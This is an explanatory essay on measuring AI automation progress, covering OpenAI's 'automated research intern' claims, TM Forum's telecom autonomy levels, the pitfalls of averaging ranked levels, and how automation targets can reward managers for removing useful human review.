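OpenAI set two dated targets instead of using a scale. In October 2025 it announced that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a more capable automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met the first target on time, according to its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set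 research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system could meet it by completing only one in five of the longer tasks. It also allows a lot of human help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. These tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition, and OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

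Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and announced the result. This is a fair criticism of treating the announcement as proof, though OpenAI also published figures, such as the rate of intervention, that make the achievement look more modest.

OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent that runs for 24 hours counts as three. If each researcher kept a single agent running day and night, the ratio would be close to 3.1, whatever the agents achieved.

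OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's task list. Every category of work grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. OpenAI counted output in tokens, which are a poor measure of influence. An agent might write thousands of tokens of code for an experiment and only a dozen to recommend abandoning it. If the researcher usually follows that advice, the agent influences the direction of research more than the share of planning tokens suggests.

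Changes in people's behaviour can be easier to interpret, and measuring them doesn't require anyone to rate the agents. OpenAI's researchers now post less often in one of the main channels where they ask colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped its help sessions because attendance fell. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. This evidence shows that researchers have changed where they go for help, but not whether the help is better.

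In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI reports that success rates on its researchers' requests generally rose between January and July. However, OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from its analysis, and open-ended research probably produces more of these than routine coding does.

### Autonomous networks in telecoms

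Telecoms companies have used a shared maturity scale for several years. TM Forum, an association of network operators and their suppliers, ranks "autonomous networks" from level 0 to level 5:

- **Level 0, manual.** The system helps with monitoring, and people do everything else.
- **Level 1, assisted.** The system carries out repetitive steps that people have set up in advance.
- **Level 2, partial autonomy.** The system runs some equipment by itself under certain conditions.
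- **Level 3, conditional autonomy.** The system senses changes as they happen and adjusts one part of the network to suit them.
- **Level 4, high autonomy.** The system works across several parts of the network and acts on predictions, for example by moving traffic away from a link that is likely to fail.
- **Level 5, full autonomy.** The system runs every service in every part of the network, from planning to repair.

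An operator finds its network's level by dividing a process, such as repairing a fault, into tasks and scoring each one according to whether people, the system or both do it. Four kinds of task resemble the stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues: observing the network, analysing a problem, deciding what to do and doing it. A fifth kind is working out what the operator wants. The operator can then combine the scores into a weighted average, so a network can have a level such as 3.2.

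China Mobile, one of the largest operators, aimed to reach level 4 by 2025. A claim to have reached that level is hard to interpret unless the operator specifies the process and the part of the network, because it may repair radio masts at level 4 but plan new ones at level 2. An outside assessor could test the claim by picking 100 recent faults at random and counting how many needed an engineer. If 40 did, level 4 would describe how the system was designed better than how it runs day to day.

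### Averages of levels

A weighted average treats the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from level 3 to level 4, although the levels are only ranked. Suppose two operators each have two tasks, finding faults and repairing them, that used to take equal staff time. The first is at level 3 on both tasks. The second is at level 1 on finding faults and level 4 on repairing them.

| | Finding faults | Repairing faults | Average level | Average staff time saved |
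|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | Level 3, saves 30% | Level 3, saves 30% | 3.0 | 30% |
| Second operator | Level 1, saves nothing | Level 4, saves 80% | 2.5 | 40% |

The first operator has the higher average, but the second has saved more work. If the savings at each level were different, the first operator could have saved more, but neither average would change. An average can also hide a dangerous weakness, such as when a network makes changes automatically but cannot detect whether they worked.

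Anthropic reports the share of work at a given level instead of averaging the levels. A telecoms operator could likewise publish the percentage of its tasks at each level. These percentages would be less convenient to publicise than a single average such as "level 3.2", but they would show whether progress came from a few tasks or many.

### Adoption and earnings

Adoption surveys measure progress more crudely, by asking companies how widely they use AI. For example, a survey might find that 45% of large companies are scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 30% a year earlier, but that the share reporting any effect on earnings is still 35%.

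In that case, wider use of agents would not have led more companies to report a financial effect. Agents might still be useful. A company pays for software and training before it sees the benefits, and competition may force it to pass the savings on to customers. Each company is also counted only once, so a firm whose gain grew from 1% to 5% of earnings would leave the 35% unchanged. Still, such a survey would not support a manager's claim that the spread of agents proves their value.

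"Scaling" is also an imprecise measure of authority. One company might count a recommender that drafts replies for 5,000 employees as scaling, while another might count a system that pays suppliers without approval. Both would raise the adoption figure equally, though the second company has delegated far more authority.

### When the level becomes a target

An automation target can reward a manager for removing people who are worth their cost. This could happen with the manufacturer's 1,000 monthly actions if, as in the earlier comparison of review costs, an error in 100 of them costs ten times as much as an error in the other 900.

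| What the manager reviews | Actions without human review | Expected monthly cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 7,800 euros |
| The 100 riskier actions | 90% | 6,900 euros |
| Nothing | 100% | 9,500 euros |

Automating the first 90% saves the company 900 euros a month. Automating the last 10% costs it 2,600 euros, but a manager whose bonus depends on the automation rate would earn more by doing it. The loss might also go unnoticed for a while, because only one of the riskier actions goes wrong in an average month and nobody would be checking them.

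A manager can meet an automation target without changing how the work is done, for example by splitting large orders into small ones that need no approval, or by no longer counting a clerk's corrections as human involvement. Some laws on automated decisions encourage the opposite, adding a reviewer who has no time to review. In both cases the company gets credit for how many people are in the process rather than for what they achieve.

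The manufacturer could reduce the problem by rewarding savings minus the cost of errors, and by setting automation targets only for actions that its risk review already allows the system to take alone. OpenAI's figures show a related difficulty with tracking a whole organisation. As agents take over the easier tasks, the hardest tasks to automate take up more of researchers' time, so the rate may rise quickly at first and then stall, even if the agents keep improving.

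### The case for a rough shared measure

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and its task list a first attempt. It argues that they are still worth publishing because forecasters otherwise rely on whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power or benchmark scores. A model may do well on a short test without being able to coordinate five projects at once. A task list at least shows which parts of the job the test left out, and it gives laboratories a common vocabulary.

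OpenAI already uses the vocabulary's categories of work, and Anthropic uses its levels. Their results are not comparable, because OpenAI counts tokens in each category while Anthropic reports the share of work at a given level. Anthropic has suggested that other laboratories publish similar measurements regularly. Even before they agree on a method, each company's trend would be informative if its own method stayed fixed. A company that changes the model it uses for rating could have the new model re-rate old records to show how much of any rise came from the change of rater.

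Outsiders could also check the ratings. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees. These evaluators could rate a random sample of work records without seeing Claude's ratings. With 400 records, their estimate of the share of work Claude leads would be accurate to within about four percentage points, enough to tell 26% from 15%.
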